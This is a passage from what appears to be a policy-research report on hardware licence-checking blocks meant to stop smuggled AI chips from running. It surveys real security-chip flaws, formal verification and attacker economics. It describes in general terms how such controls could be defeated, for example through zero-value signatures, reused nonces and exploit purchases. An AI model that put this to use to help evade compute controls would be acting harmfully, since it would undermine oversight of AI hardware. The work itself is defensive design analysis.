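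They describe several ways to weaken that link. Designers can keep the teams apart, which at best makes their failures independent, and anything the teams still have in common will make the result worse than that. Designers can also force the teams to use different methods, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. In what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, designers work out which threats are most likely to get past one layer and make the next layer especially strong against those. Littlewood and Strigini note that programmers rarely attempt this. Knight and Leveson made a similar suggestion in 1986, observing that hardware engineers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and then change the designs to prevent it.

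The usage allowance is a good place to try this. In the invented bug described earlier, the counter rolls over because the block subtracts one tick late. A second team could be told to build a counter that never subtracts. Its block would store the total number of operations licensed and the total number used, and would permit another only while the second number is smaller than the first. If this team also updated its counter one tick late, the block would let one extra operation through and then stop. The same misjudgement about timing that opens the first block for centuries would gain the attacker a single operation on the second. (The instruction has to be precise, since a block that checks only whether the two totals are different would stay open once the number used had passed the number licensed.)

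This works only for traps that somebody has thought of. The shared errors in the experiments surprised the people who ran them, and a specification that prescribes too many differences may cause new mistakes. For unknown traps, a chipmaker has to rely on the teams' natural differences, and has little chance of measuring how large those are. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs and a million tests, while a chipmaker might have five blocks. The chipmaker can still take every bug that auditors find in one block during development and check the other four for the same mistake, whether or not the same input triggers it.

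## Flaws shared across shipped security chips

Companies have long sold products that check signatures, guard a device's start-up code and generate keys, which is similar to the work of a licence-checking block. Four flaws that researchers disclosed between 2017 and 2025 show more directly than student programs what goes wrong in such products and how far one error can spread. These four are famous because they were serious, so they don't indicate how common such flaws are.

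### A signature check that depended on a shared secret

Microcode is a set of built-in instructions that controls how a processor runs programs. AMD can fix processors it has already sold by issuing microcode patches, which the processors should load only if AMD has signed them. In 2024, five Google researchers found a way to make AMD processors accept patches that AMD had not signed.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes an explanation of the flaw in how AMD processors verified microcode signatures. A signature covers a short digest of a message, so it is safe only if nobody can find another message with the same digest. AMD calculated the digest with CMAC, a function meant for two parties who share a secret key and want to confirm that a message has not changed. Anyone who knows the key can construct a second message with the same digest. Every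 processor needed the key to check signatures, so extracting it from one processor was enough to attack all the others that used the same key.

The researchers recognized the key in an old AMD Zen 1 processor as the worked example in a standard from NIST, the US standards agency. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. Later in the *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) thread, Solar Designer guesses that AMD's engineers did not realize the key had to be secret. If so, a tested example from a standard would have seemed a sensible choice.

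AMD first listed its Zen 1 to Zen 4 server processors as vulnerable, then added Zen 5 in April 2025, bringing the total to five generations. According to MiTAC's *Security Center* (2025), the attack requires administrator rights on the machine, and AMD had no reports of anyone using it. The need for administrator rights is less reassuring for an AI chip, because a smuggler would have them.

AMD could repair the flaw because it could change the checking routine, which would be impossible in a security block that cannot be updated. It sent its customers a fix with a secure digest function within three months of Google's report. More than a year later, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still warned that an operating-system update is not enough and that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's maker.

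A second design would have helped if its team had chosen an ordinary digest function. The circuit calculated CMAC correctly, so a proof that it did so would not have revealed the flaw. The engineers would have needed to prove that the whole signature scheme was secure. That means stating the condition that nobody can find two messages with the same digest, then checking whether CMAC meets it.

The case also qualifies Petrie's claim that a block with only a public key has no secret to extract. AMD used public-key signatures too, but its choice of digest function made them depend on a secret in every chip. AMD's processors recognized the company's public key by its digest, so the researchers could make false keys that matched. That part of the attack would fail against Petrie's block, which has the key itself wired in. But the researchers could also make a patch that matched the digest of one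 AMD had signed, and wiring in the key would not prevent that.

### Start-up code that nobody could change

The first code an iPhone runs is in read-only memory inside its processor. Apple calls this code SecureROM, and it checks that the software the phone loads next comes from Apple. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit that lets someone run their own code at this stage.

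Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, attribute the checkm8 exploit to a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The error was in all seven generations of iPhone processor from the A5 to the A11, and in some iPads, Apple Watches and Apple TVs. Apple could not patch it, so the only certain remedy was to replace the device.

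The attacker must have the device in hand, connect it to a computer as it starts and repeat the attack after each restart. These limits protect a phone's owner from strangers, but they would hardly hinder someone who was unlocking their own chips and could leave them running for weeks. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in many of the phones, provided a more useful limit. Hatleback and colleagues note that an attacker who controlled the start-up code still could not read the data the Enclave protected without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. The Enclave helped because it did not rely on the start-up code to protect that data.

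A proof that SecureROM used memory correctly would have ruled out the error. A simpler, fixed circuit that never allocates or releases memory would also have ruled it out. This favours Petrie's small block over a larger security processor that runs changeable software.

The next chips, the A12 and A13, had a different flaw. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the security firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit for both chips in June 2026, nearly eight years after the A12 went on sale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, the exploit combines a hardware vulnerability in the USB controller with a configuration mistake in SecureROM, and also affects the S4 and S5 chips. A proof about the start-up code would probably have assumed that the USB controller worked as documented. Petrie's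 block is safer in this respect because it treats everything outside it as untrusted, but the same problem could arise inside the block if the team bought one of its parts from a supplier.

### One library under many brands

The ROCA flaw was in a component that generated RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out the primes. The German chipmaker Infineon wrote a library that used a shortcut to choose the primes, which left a pattern in them. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) used this pattern to recover the primes from the public key alone.

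CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 17 days and $40,300 of rented computing. Breaking a 1024-bit key would take at most 45 minutes and $76. In both cases, the average cost would be half the maximum.

Infineon used the library in a wide range of chips, which other companies built into their own security tokens, according to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu all had to issue updates. A buyer who chose several brands of token to avoid relying on one supplier could easily have ended up with the same library in all of them. The library had been in smart cards and other certified devices since at least 2012, according to Black Duck's *What is ROCA?*, so certification had missed the pattern for about five years. Updates could prevent new weak keys, but owners also had to replace existing ones.

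A proof that the library always produced two primes and a working key would have succeeded, because it would not have required the primes to be unpredictable. Unpredictability depends on all the keys the library might produce, so checking that one key works cannot establish it. A second library would have helped if every message had needed signatures from both libraries' keys.

In Petrie's design, the authorizer generates the keys rather than the blocks, and he recommends that it use certified hardware security modules. If a module produced weak keys, an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key in the blocks and then issue licences for every chip. Five independent block designs would not prevent this if all their keys came from the same kind of module. ROCA does not affect ECDSA, but Petrie also suggests adding blocks that use other public-key algorithms. If one of them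 used an RSA key from Infineon's library, forging its licences would have cost at most $40,300, a trivial sum for the billion-dollar project he has in mind.

The blocks do have to generate nonces, and nonce generation can fail too. In a separate bulletin, AMD reports that a random-number instruction on its Zen 5 processors could return zero too often while signalling success. The flaw affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms but not the 64-bit form. A similar fault could defeat Petrie's main block but not his stored-counter block, which is a good reason to include the latter.

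### A signature made of zeros

Oracle's Java software contained an error in checking ECDSA signatures, the type that Petrie's main block uses. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If z is the digest of the message, G a fixed point on the elliptic curve and Q the public key, the signature is valid when

x-coordinate of (z/s)·G + (r/s)·Q = r.

The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime n, and both r and s must lie between 1 and n − 1. Feisty Duck's *Two Zeros Bypass Java's ECDSA Signature Check* explains that the checker should first confirm that neither number is zero, and that Java's did not. Division by zero has no meaning, but a common method of dividing in this arithmetic returns zero instead of reporting an error. If r and s are both zero, z and Q drop out of the calculation, and the checker compares zero with zero. Arch Linux's *CVE-2022-21449 log*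 confirms that Java accepted a blank signature for any message and any public key.

Madden, in *CVE-2022-21449*, compares this to the blank identity card in *Doctor Who* that shows people whatever the Doctor wants them to see. He reported the flaw to Oracle in November 2021, and Oracle released a fix in April 2022, according to The Record's *Experts warn of need to patch critical cryptographic Java bug*. Amazon also had to update Corretto, its edition of Java, because Corretto uses the same open-source code.

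The error appeared in Java 15, when Oracle replaced the C++ signature checker with one written in Java. A system that required both versions to accept a signature would have rejected the blank one. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for separate designs, because the two versions implemented the same algorithm for the same product but did not share the bug.

Random testing had almost no chance of finding the flaw, because two random 256-bit numbers are both zero about once in 2⁵¹² attempts. Wycheproof, Google's collection of tests for known cryptographic mistakes, would have caught it. A proof would have too, as long as the specification included the allowed range for r and s. If the specification had only the equation, a proof of the faulty checker could have succeeded, because some theorem provers define division by zero as zero. Petrie's block is at risk of the same flaw, because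 small elliptic-curve circuits often divide by the same method, which needs only multiplication.

### What five teams would have to keep apart

These products came to share flaws in ordinary ways. Infineon's customers built its library into their products, and Oracle and Amazon used the same open-source code. Apple kept its start-up code through several generations and used a faulty USB controller in more than one line of chips. AMD copied its key from a published standard and kept using it.

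Teams designing security blocks would have similar reasons to share. Petrie notes that chip designers routinely use circuits from other companies. A team would probably most like to buy the signature checker, because it is the hardest part to get right. If all five teams bought the same one, any flaw in it would be in all five blocks.

| What the teams might share | How one error could spread | Possible rule |
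|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic core | One kind of malformed licence opens every block | Each team writes its own |
| Random number circuit | Nonces repeat in every block | Use different circuits, and stored counters in some blocks |
| Published standard | Teams copy the same example or misread the same passage | Use several algorithms and forbid example keys |
| Test suite | Every team misses what the tests leave out | Each team writes its own tests first |
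| Design tool | A fault in turning RTL into gates affects every block | Use tools from different companies |
| Reviewer | One person overlooks the same mistake five times | Appoint separate reviewers, who compare findings later |

It would be a mistake for the teams to share no tests or reviewers. Keeping one team from using Wycheproof to preserve its independence would only make that team's block worse. If engineers fix the bugs a test reveals without adding new ones, running the test on more blocks cannot raise the chance that all five are flawed. The remaining bugs may be more alike, but there will be fewer of them. It seems best to keep the teams apart while they design their blocks and then run everyone's tests on all five.

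Other things are hard to separate. Only a few companies sell the leading chip-design tools, so some teams would probably have to share one. Blocks on the same chip also share a factory, a power supply, a clock and a reset signal. A reset fault that left the usage allowance at a random value when the chip started could affect every block, however different their RTL. Each team could guard against this in its own way, but only if somebody had told them not to assume the reset works.

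### Three smart cards and one secret key

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built Myst, the closest precedent for combining security chips from different suppliers, and described it in *A Touch of Evil* (2017). Myst holds a secret key and uses it to sign or decrypt messages. Its circuit board carries 120 smart cards in 40 groups of three, and the cards in each group come from different manufacturers. The key stays secret as long as one card in the group is uncompromised, even if nobody knows which one.

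To create a key, each card generates a random secret number, xᵢ. The private key is the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ (again as a remainder after division by n), but no card ever holds it. Each card reveals only xᵢ·G, and adding these three points gives the public key. Someone who knows two of the secret numbers still knows nothing about the sum if the third is random.

A malicious card might wait for the other two points and then choose its own so that the total matches a private key it holds. To prevent this, each card must first send the others a digest of its point, which commits it to that choice. When the device signs a message, each card calculates part of the signature from its own number. An ordinary computer adds the parts into a single signature that anyone can check with the public key.

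The extra cards add little time because they work in parallel. Signing takes about 517 milliseconds and decryption about 119. Mavroudis and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 1% compared with a single card. Creating a key takes 303 milliseconds longer with three cards than with one, but keys are rarely created. The whole board can perform 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second.

Mavroudis and colleagues give the probability that a group of k cards is secure as 1 − pᵏ, where p is the probability that each card is flawed or malicious. For three cards and a p of 0.2, the result is 0.992. The formula assumes that the cards fail independently, which did not hold in the experiments with separately written programs.

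Myst's software is a more obvious weakness. Every card runs the same program, so Myst protects against a bad chip but not against a logic bug in that code. Mavroudis and colleagues trust the developer to leave no flaws in the program, and they acknowledge that the device offers no guarantee if the program or its cryptographic settings are wrong. They also wrote a library of elliptic-curve operations for cards whose makers do not provide them, and a mistake in it could affect several brands at once.

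Myst would withstand a flaw like ROCA in one supplier's chips. If one card generated a weak secret number, the other two would still keep the sum secret. Two of Myst's designers, Petr Svenda and Dusan Klinec, also helped discover ROCA. The Myst paper lists Infineon among the possible suppliers. The protection depends on knowing where the chips come from. An operator who chose three brands of token in 2017 without asking who made the chips inside could have ended up with Infineon's library in all three.

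Because Myst requires all three cards, any one of them can also stop its group from working. Myst could instead require only two of the three, which would prevent a single card from shutting down the group but make theft easier, as with licence keys split among several parties.

The authorizer could use Myst's method more directly than the chip could, by splitting its signing key among cards from different suppliers. A manageable number of Myst's boards could sign fast enough. In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day. That comes to about 23,000 signatures a second, which would take about 300 boards, or closer to 400 if they also do a preparatory step that Mavroudis and colleagues left out of their timing. An attacker who took over a computer permitted to use the cards could still get false licences signed, but could not extract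 the key.

The blocks would have to check Schnorr signatures, the kind Myst produces, instead of ECDSA signatures. Both kinds rely on elliptic curves, but checking a Schnorr signature does not involve dividing by part of the signature, the step that let Java accept signatures made of zeros.

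## What formal verification has caught, missed and left out of reach

A proof could have ruled out the memory error in Apple's start-up code and, with the right specification, the missing check in Oracle's Java. It is harder to produce such a proof before anyone knows where the flaw is, but researchers have done so for a few security devices about as complicated as a licence-checking block. Other researchers have measured how often similar tools miss bugs in larger chips.

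### Three small devices and the bugs in them

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presents Knox, a set of tools for verifying a small security device as a whole, from its software down to the signals on its wires. The researchers built three devices to test it. One returns a stored secret when given the correct PIN and refuses after ten wrong guesses, another hashes passwords together with a secret, and the third generates six-digit login codes.

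Knox proves that an attacker who can set a device's input wires and read its output wires at every clock tick can't get more out of the device than its specification allows. The proof shows that a simulator given the same inputs would always produce exactly the same outputs, even though it doesn't know the device's secrets and can only use the operations in the specification, such as submitting a guess at the PIN. For a licence-checking block, a proof like this would cover malformed licences, badly timed requests and anything else an attacker might send.

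| Device | Lines of core specification | Lines of hardware code | Lines of software | Lines of proof | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup | 32 | 2,670 | 190 | 470 | 3.6 hours |
| Password hasher | 5 | 3,020 | 240 | 650 | 1.3 hours |
| Login-code token | 10 | 2,950 | 360 | 830 | 0.9 hours |

The core specifications leave out the definitions of standard algorithms, and the times are for a desktop processor from about 2014. Proving that the PIN device also survives a sudden loss of power took about 16 hours. Each line of the designs needed at most a quarter of a line of proof, compared with 48 lines for seL4, probably because an automatic solver does most of the proving in Knox.

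Verification exposed at least five bugs in the researchers' own devices. The most instructive was in the PIN device, which took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the count after a right one. An attacker could cut the power after a right guess would have reset the count but before a wrong one would have raised it, and so try every PIN without using up any guesses. The program gave correct answers and handled power cuts properly, so tests of those two things would have missed the bug. Petrie's stored-counter block also has to keep a count through power cuts, and its designers would need to prove that it always records a licence as used before raising the usage allowance.

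Another bug was in the password hasher's hardware. Just after a reset, the hashing circuit could receive a stray command, because it read the address wires before the processor had set them. This happened only if the wires started with one particular value, so testing would rarely have caught it.

Knox does not handle public-key signatures or true random number generators, both of which Petrie's main block uses. Knox's proofs also exclude physical attacks, which the block has to resist.

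### A verified device that signs

In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues address public-key signatures. Knox compares the circuit with the specification in one step, but for elliptic-curve arithmetic the two differ too much for a solver to handle. Their framework, Parfait, adds three levels in between: a program in a language designed for proofs, then the same program in C and in assembly. They prove that each level matches the one above, then combine the proofs. This also lets them reuse existing work, including a verified cryptography library and the CompCert compiler.

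They verified four devices, one for each pairing of two programs with two processors. The largest device signs messages with ECDSA on Ibex, the processor used in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project. It has 13,500 lines of hardware code and 2,300 lines of software, but its specification has only 40 lines. The proof has about 500 lines for the program and 310 for the hardware, and checking the hardware took 80 hours of computing. Moving both programs to the second processor took two hours of a developer's time and ten new lines of proof, plus another 100 hours of computing for the signing program.

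Ibex was not designed with verification in mind, so a purpose-built block should be easier to verify. However, the verified device makes signatures, so its main danger is leaking the key, whereas a licence-checking block has to reject every false signature. Athalye and colleagues also list the kinds of bug that Parfait would catch, not bugs that it did catch, so their results are better evidence of the size of device that engineers can verify than of how well verification finds bugs. The verified signer makes 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices, but that difference would hardly matter to a block that needs a new licence once or twice a day.

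More importantly, they replaced Ibex's multiplier with a plain multiplication instruction in the RTL and left the design tool to generate the gates. The proof therefore doesn't cover the gates that perform multiplication, which is one of the hardest operations to verify automatically. A chipmaker that did the same would need a separate proof that the tool had built the multiplier correctly.

### A counter that wraps in OpenTitan

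The usage-allowance bug described earlier is invented, but OpenTitan contained a real one much like it. *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees* (Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an untrusted component from another company could interfere with the trusted components of Earl Grey, a complete OpenTitan chip design.

One verification tool compares two copies of the chip. The trusted components start in the same state in both copies and receive the same inputs from outside, while the untrusted components can do anything. If a trusted output differs between the copies, an untrusted component must have caused the difference. Engineers therefore don't have to think of the attacks beforehand.

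All of Earl Grey's components are trusted, so the researchers added two untrusted ones and a circuit to control what those two could access. They found eight weaknesses, some in the new circuit and some in the existing hardware. In one, an untrusted component could delay the main processor by sending a request at the same moment. Giving the processor priority did not fix this, because its requests could still get stuck in a queue behind other requests, so the researchers had to build a separate connection for trusted messages.

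The weakness that resembles the usage-allowance bug was in OpenTitan's original code. A routing circuit counts the requests awaiting a reply. If an untrusted component sends an unrequested reply when the count is zero, the circuit subtracts one and the counter wraps around. The trusted component that relies on the counter then can't communicate with the rest of the chip until a reset. Mehmedagić and colleagues carried out the attack in simulation, and OpenTitan's developers acknowledged the security risk. The standard chip has no untrusted component that could exploit the weakness. Still, a team building a chip specifically for security made a mistake that would unlock the chip if it occurred in a usage allowance.

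Designing and verifying the new access controls took about three person-months and 19 rounds of changes. The final proof finished in about 18 hours on a desktop computer, even though the chip has almost 14 million stored bits. This was feasible because the tool did not have to analyze the inner workings of any component that the interference never reached.

This proof depends on conditions that somebody has to enforce. For example, if the tool finds an attack that needs a debug command from outside, the engineers may rule out the attack by assuming that nobody will send that command. That may be reasonable for a company's own server, but someone with a smuggled chip can send it.

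Fast, complicated processors are harder to verify. MIT CSAIL's *Giving verification more logic and more scale* reports that baseline methods often failed to prove such processors secure within seven days. The newer method it describes, Contract Shadow Logic, does better and can find vulnerabilities with a few hundred lines of extra code, whereas an earlier version of the two-copy method needed more than 20,000 lines in some cases.

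### Thirty-one bugs in one chip

Successful proofs do not show how many bugs the same tools would miss. To test this, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019), in *HardFails*, worked with Intel engineers to plant bugs in open-source chip designs, many of them modelled on flaws in real products, and ran a competition to find them. Fifty-four teams entered, seven from industry and the rest from universities. They had two months to search a simpler chip, followed by an eight-hour final on a more complex one, PULPissimo.

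The published results cover 31 bugs in PULPissimo. The researchers planted 21 of them, and the other ten were already there. After the competition, the researchers tried to detect all 31 themselves with two of the formal verification tools that chip companies use most.

| Who found the bug | Planted | Already present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the teams and the formal tools | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Formal tools only | 6 | 1 | 7 |
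| Teams only | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The formal tools found 15 bugs and the teams found 19, mostly by reading the code and running simulations. Dessouky and colleagues also credit one team with two of the bugs listed here as "formal tools only", so the teams may have found slightly more. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the teams had only eight hours with this chip in the final, while the people using the formal tools knew about every bug before they started.

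Even with that advantage, the researchers could write a suitable property for only 17 of the 31 bugs. The tools caught 15 of those 17. So 14 of the 16 missed bugs had no suitable property for the tools to check, and the tools missed only two bugs for which they had one.

The bugs that only the formal tools caught include a password check that compared only 31 of 32 bits. Someone reading the code can easily miss this, but it clearly breaks a rule that every bit must match. A licence check could contain the same kind of mistake. The bugs that only the teams caught include a debug port with no password and a password written permanently into the hardware. A person can see that such a design is unwise, but a formal tool can't flag it unless someone has stated the rule it breaks.

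The whole design was also too large for the tool, which ran out of memory and crashed, so the researchers had to choose which parts of the chip to include for each bug. But size does not explain every miss, because two of the five bugs that nobody found were each in a single module of fewer than 400 lines. One of them prevented the chip from switching on a more secure version of its processor. Another of the five, an encryption key in unprotected memory, was hard to judge from the RTL because firmware decides which memory is protected.

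A licence-checking block has no firmware and few modules, which removes some of these difficulties. Tools have also improved since 2019, and the OpenTitan study shows that one broad property can replace a long list of specific ones. But that property covers only interference between components, so checking it would not reveal a weak hash function or a licence that grants too much work.

### What AI has added so far

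Writing properties was the main difficulty in *HardFails*, so AI that could write them well would make a big difference. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of tools that use language models to identify what needs protecting, describe threats, plan tests, write properties and repair RTL. For most of these tools, it describes what they do but gives no detection rate or number of false alarms. In one measured result, a group of language models fixed a set of security bugs better than earlier automatic tools. The survey also reports that one research team found general-purpose models limited at writing properties and trained a specialized model instead.

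Hasan and colleagues then tried an automated AI workflow on part of NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from Nvidia. They chose the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The AI identified the signals that needed protection, identified a request from an untrusted source as the threat, and wrote a test plan and test code. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests. The researchers saw 30 of them reach other parts of the accelerator and counted these as security violations. The remaining request was for an address that no part uses.

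All 30 violations occur because the request format has no field for the sender's privileges, which leaves the module nothing to check. This may be harmless if another circuit filters requests first, but Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from this module alone whether one does. They did not compare the AI with unaided engineers. A simulation of 31 requests also cannot prove how the module handles other inputs. The case study shows that AI can produce working tests for part of a real AI accelerator, but it does not show how many bugs the AI would miss. Models are improving quickly, so a chipmaker should probably test them on bugs it has planted itself instead of relying on published results.

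### Testing the specification

AI-written properties can also give false assurance, because a property may be true of the design but so weak that a badly flawed design would satisfy it too. Hasan and colleagues say a generated property is useful only if it meaningfully constrains the design.

Engineers can test this by planting bugs in a copy of the block and seeing whether any proof fails. For the usage allowance, for example, the three simple properties given earlier together require that a reset sets the allowance to zero and that only an accepted licence can raise it. A stronger rule, the equation proved earlier, requires the allowance plus the operations permitted since the last reset to equal the operations licensed since then. Another rule requires a new nonce for each licence.

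| Planted bug | Three simple properties | Equation | New-nonce rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance falls one tick late and can wrap | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Reset leaves the old allowance in place | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Allowance never falls | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Each licence adds twice the right amount | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Block accepts the same licence twice | Missed | Missed | Caught |
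| Block accepts a signature made of zeros | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A block whose allowance never fell would satisfy all three simple properties, and the chip could then run on one licence until somebody switched it off. The equation catches this. No rule in the table catches the signature made of zeros, because they all rely on the signature checker's answer being correct. Catching that bug requires a separate property about the checker itself.

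Ideally, people who didn't write the specification would plant the bugs. They can also reuse past bugs, such as those in shipped chips. The test still won't reveal a kind of bug that nobody has thought of.

### From the RTL to working gates

Even a perfect specification applies only to the RTL, so engineers still need an equivalence checker to confirm that the gates match the RTL. The checker and the tool that produced the gates are less likely to share a fault if they come from different companies. Engineers should run the checker on the final circuit, after other tools have added test connections and adjusted the timing.

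The proof treats every signal as a clean zero or one at each clock tick, but signals in a real circuit take time to travel. Engineers use timing analysis to confirm that each signal arrives before the next tick, within a stated range of voltage and temperature. An attacker can push the chip outside that range. Knox's proofs, for example, assume that nobody applies five volts to an input designed for 3.3. Laboratory tests with voltage changes and lasers can show how a block fails under such attacks, and sensors can stop the chip when its voltage or clock looks wrong. Neither gives the certainty of a proof, so protection against these attacks depends more on having many copies of the block.

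### Random numbers

Petrie's random number generator relies on physical noise, which RTL doesn't describe. Athalye and colleagues suggest that a device verified with Knox could instead calculate random-looking numbers from a seed supplied by the computer it is connected to. This would be dangerous for a licence-checking block because the chip's owner may be the attacker. An owner who supplied the same seed after every restart would get the same nonces and could reuse old licences.

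A master's thesis by Zhao (2024) extends Knox's definition to devices with true random number generators. That would let engineers verify the logic around the generator, but they would still have to assume its output was unpredictable.

A standard statistical test might miss a flaw that leaves only 30 unpredictable bits in each 128-bit nonce if the circuit calculates the other 98 from them in a way that looks random. An owner with 10,000 licensed chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day, could record a billion licences in 50 days. With this flaw, there are only about 1.07 billion possible nonces, so the recorded licences would cover about 61% of them. If the authorities then stopped issuing licences, the owner could restart a chip and immediately unlock most of its blocks. With 40 unpredictable bits, the same collection would unlock only about one block in 1,100.

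The authorizer is well placed to notice such a flaw because it sees every nonce. Properly random 128-bit nonces should never repeat in practice. With only 40 unpredictable bits, these chips would produce roughly 180 repeats on the first day, and far more with 30. But checking for repeats would not expose a generator whose numbers never repeated but could be predicted by someone who knew its secret. An owner who knew it could request licences for future nonces. Petrie's stored-counter block has predictable nonces by design, so the authorizer would have to refuse to sign ahead of the count.

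### Paths with no block on them

A chip's useful work could bypass a security block even if the block has been formally verified. Petrie proposes a layout audit to check for this, and software could do much of the audit. The auditors would treat the chip's list of gates and connections as a network, mark where data enters the computing units and where results leave, delete every operation that a block controls, and search for any remaining route from entry to exit. The search time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network, so the search should be practical even for a chip far too large for a model checker.

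If the chip has five types of block, the auditors can repeat the search five times, deleting only one type each time. If no route remains in any of the five searches, every route passes through all five types.

The search would also find harmless routes, such as test connections, and somebody would have to examine each one. The search works only for blocks that cut off data when they are locked. If a locked block sends packets to the wrong place instead, as Petrie's packet switch might, the route is still there. The auditors would then have to show that nobody could design a program to use the misdirected packets.

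### Finished chips

A factory could also make chips that differ from the verified design, for example if someone adds malicious logic to the layout during manufacture. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to fix weaknesses in typical layouts before manufacture, while three experts played the attackers. These defences make a layout harder to tamper with, but a buyer still has to check what the factory produced.

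The main check is to compare microscope images of a sample of chips with the layout. How well this works depends on how many changes the comparison misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks of 16,000 gates each, and the software wrongly flags one gate in 10,000. The inspectors would then have 16,000 false alarms to examine on every chip. Having many identical blocks would help, because the inspectors could compare them with one another and look for any that differ.

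Redundancy also makes sabotage harder to hide. If unlocking the chip requires changes to more than 5,000 blocks, the inspectors need to notice only one of them. But if the microscope can't show a certain type of change, the inspectors would miss it in every block. A saboteur might also alter something that all the blocks share, such as the reset signal, so the inspectors should examine the shared parts most carefully.

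### What "verified" would have to mean

A government should accept a claim that a block has "passed formal verification" only if it identifies the exact design file and states what the engineers proved about it and what they assumed. For Petrie's main block, the claim might be that from any reset, and for any inputs, the block never permits more operations than its accepted licences allow, and that it accepts a licence only if the signature on a new nonce is valid. The proof would assume that the voltage and clock stay within range, that the random numbers are unpredictable and that nobody can forge a signature.

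A rival state would want to repeat the proof itself. This need not take long, since checking the hardware of the largest Parfait device took 80 hours of machine time and the final OpenTitan proof took 18. Athalye and colleagues have published the code for Knox and Parfait, and Mehmedagić and colleagues have published their changes to OpenTitan. However, the OpenTitan proof needs a commercial tool, which a rival state might be unable to buy or unwilling to trust. Parfait uses open tools, but relying on its result means trusting several compilers, a solver and a written argument that connects the separate proofs. A cautious state could use a second solver, or one that records each step so that a small independent program can check it.

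The block's design can be public because the only key it contains is public. The search for unguarded paths, however, needs the gates and connections of the whole AI chip. These are among the chipmaker's most valuable secrets, and its government would be unlikely to want a rival to have them. The chipmaker could let inspectors from both sides run the search on an isolated computer at its offices and take away only the result. The inspectors would also need to confirm that the factory used the same files. They could record a digest of the files and later compare images of randomly chosen chips with the layout in those files.

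## What each added design costs the attacker and the defender

When a chipmaker adds a second block design, it pays for another round of design, proof and testing, and the attacker has to look for another bug. Each exploit works on every chip that contains the design it targets, so the attacker pays for it only once. The useful comparison is therefore between the total price of the exploits and the total value of the chips they unlock.

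### What the exploits might cost

The main adversary Petrie considers, a secret project with $1 billion, could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. That is more than three times the $30,000 price Baker and colleagues give for an H100. Spending that much makes sense only if the project wants more than 10,000 chips or cannot get usable ones any other way.

The closest published prices are for phone exploits. Apple reports that the exploit chains used in mercenary spyware cost millions of dollars to develop. It pays up to $2 million for a comparable chain, or more than $5 million with bonuses. Brokers who resell exploits offer more. According to Red Hot Cyber, Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, and a Russian broker, Operation Zero, has offered up to $20 million. Most flaws earn far less. Apple's programme has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, an average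 of roughly $44,000 each.

Suppose an exploit for one block design costs as much as one of these phone exploits, and the chip has five such designs. The last column uses the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

| Price of one exploit | Price of five | Per chip, for 10,000 chips | Per chip, for 140,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $10 million | $1,000 | $71 |
| $7 million | $35 million | $3,500 | $250 |
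| $20 million | $100 million | $10,000 | $714 |

Even at the highest price, five exploits cost a third of what 10,000 chips are worth and a tenth of the billion-dollar budget. The five would cost more than the chips only if each exploit cost more than $60 million.

Phone exploit prices are a poor guide to the cost of attacking a licence-checking block, though. The most expensive phone exploits work remotely without the victim touching anything, whereas someone with a smuggled chip has physical access to it. Apple's top reward for breaking into a locked phone with physical access is $500,000, a quarter of its top reward for a remote attack. On the other hand, a phone exploit loses its value once Apple issues a patch. An exploit for a block that nobody can patch would last as long as the chip, so a buyer might pay more for it. The published prices are also unreliable. SecurityWeek reports that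 Operation Zero's chief executive has claimed the company's rivals probably pay more than their public lists show.

The flaws found in shipped security chips would be a better guide to the attacker's cost, but the people who found them don't seem to have published what they spent. One researcher released checkm8 and five researchers found the AMD flaw, so a search does not always take a large team.

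### Paying for a search that may find nothing

An attacker can buy an existing exploit from a broker, but attacking a new block means paying for a search that may fail, since a small block may have no exploitable bug. That risk affects the attacker's decision more than the price does.

Suppose again that each design has a 0.2 chance of containing an exploitable bug, and that a thorough search always finds one if it is there. The attacker searches the designs one at a time and gives up on reaching a design without a bug. If the chip has k independent designs in series and the unlocked chips are worth V, the attack pays on average only if one search costs less than

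V × 0.2ᵏ ÷ (1 + 0.2 + … + 0.2ᵏ⁻¹).

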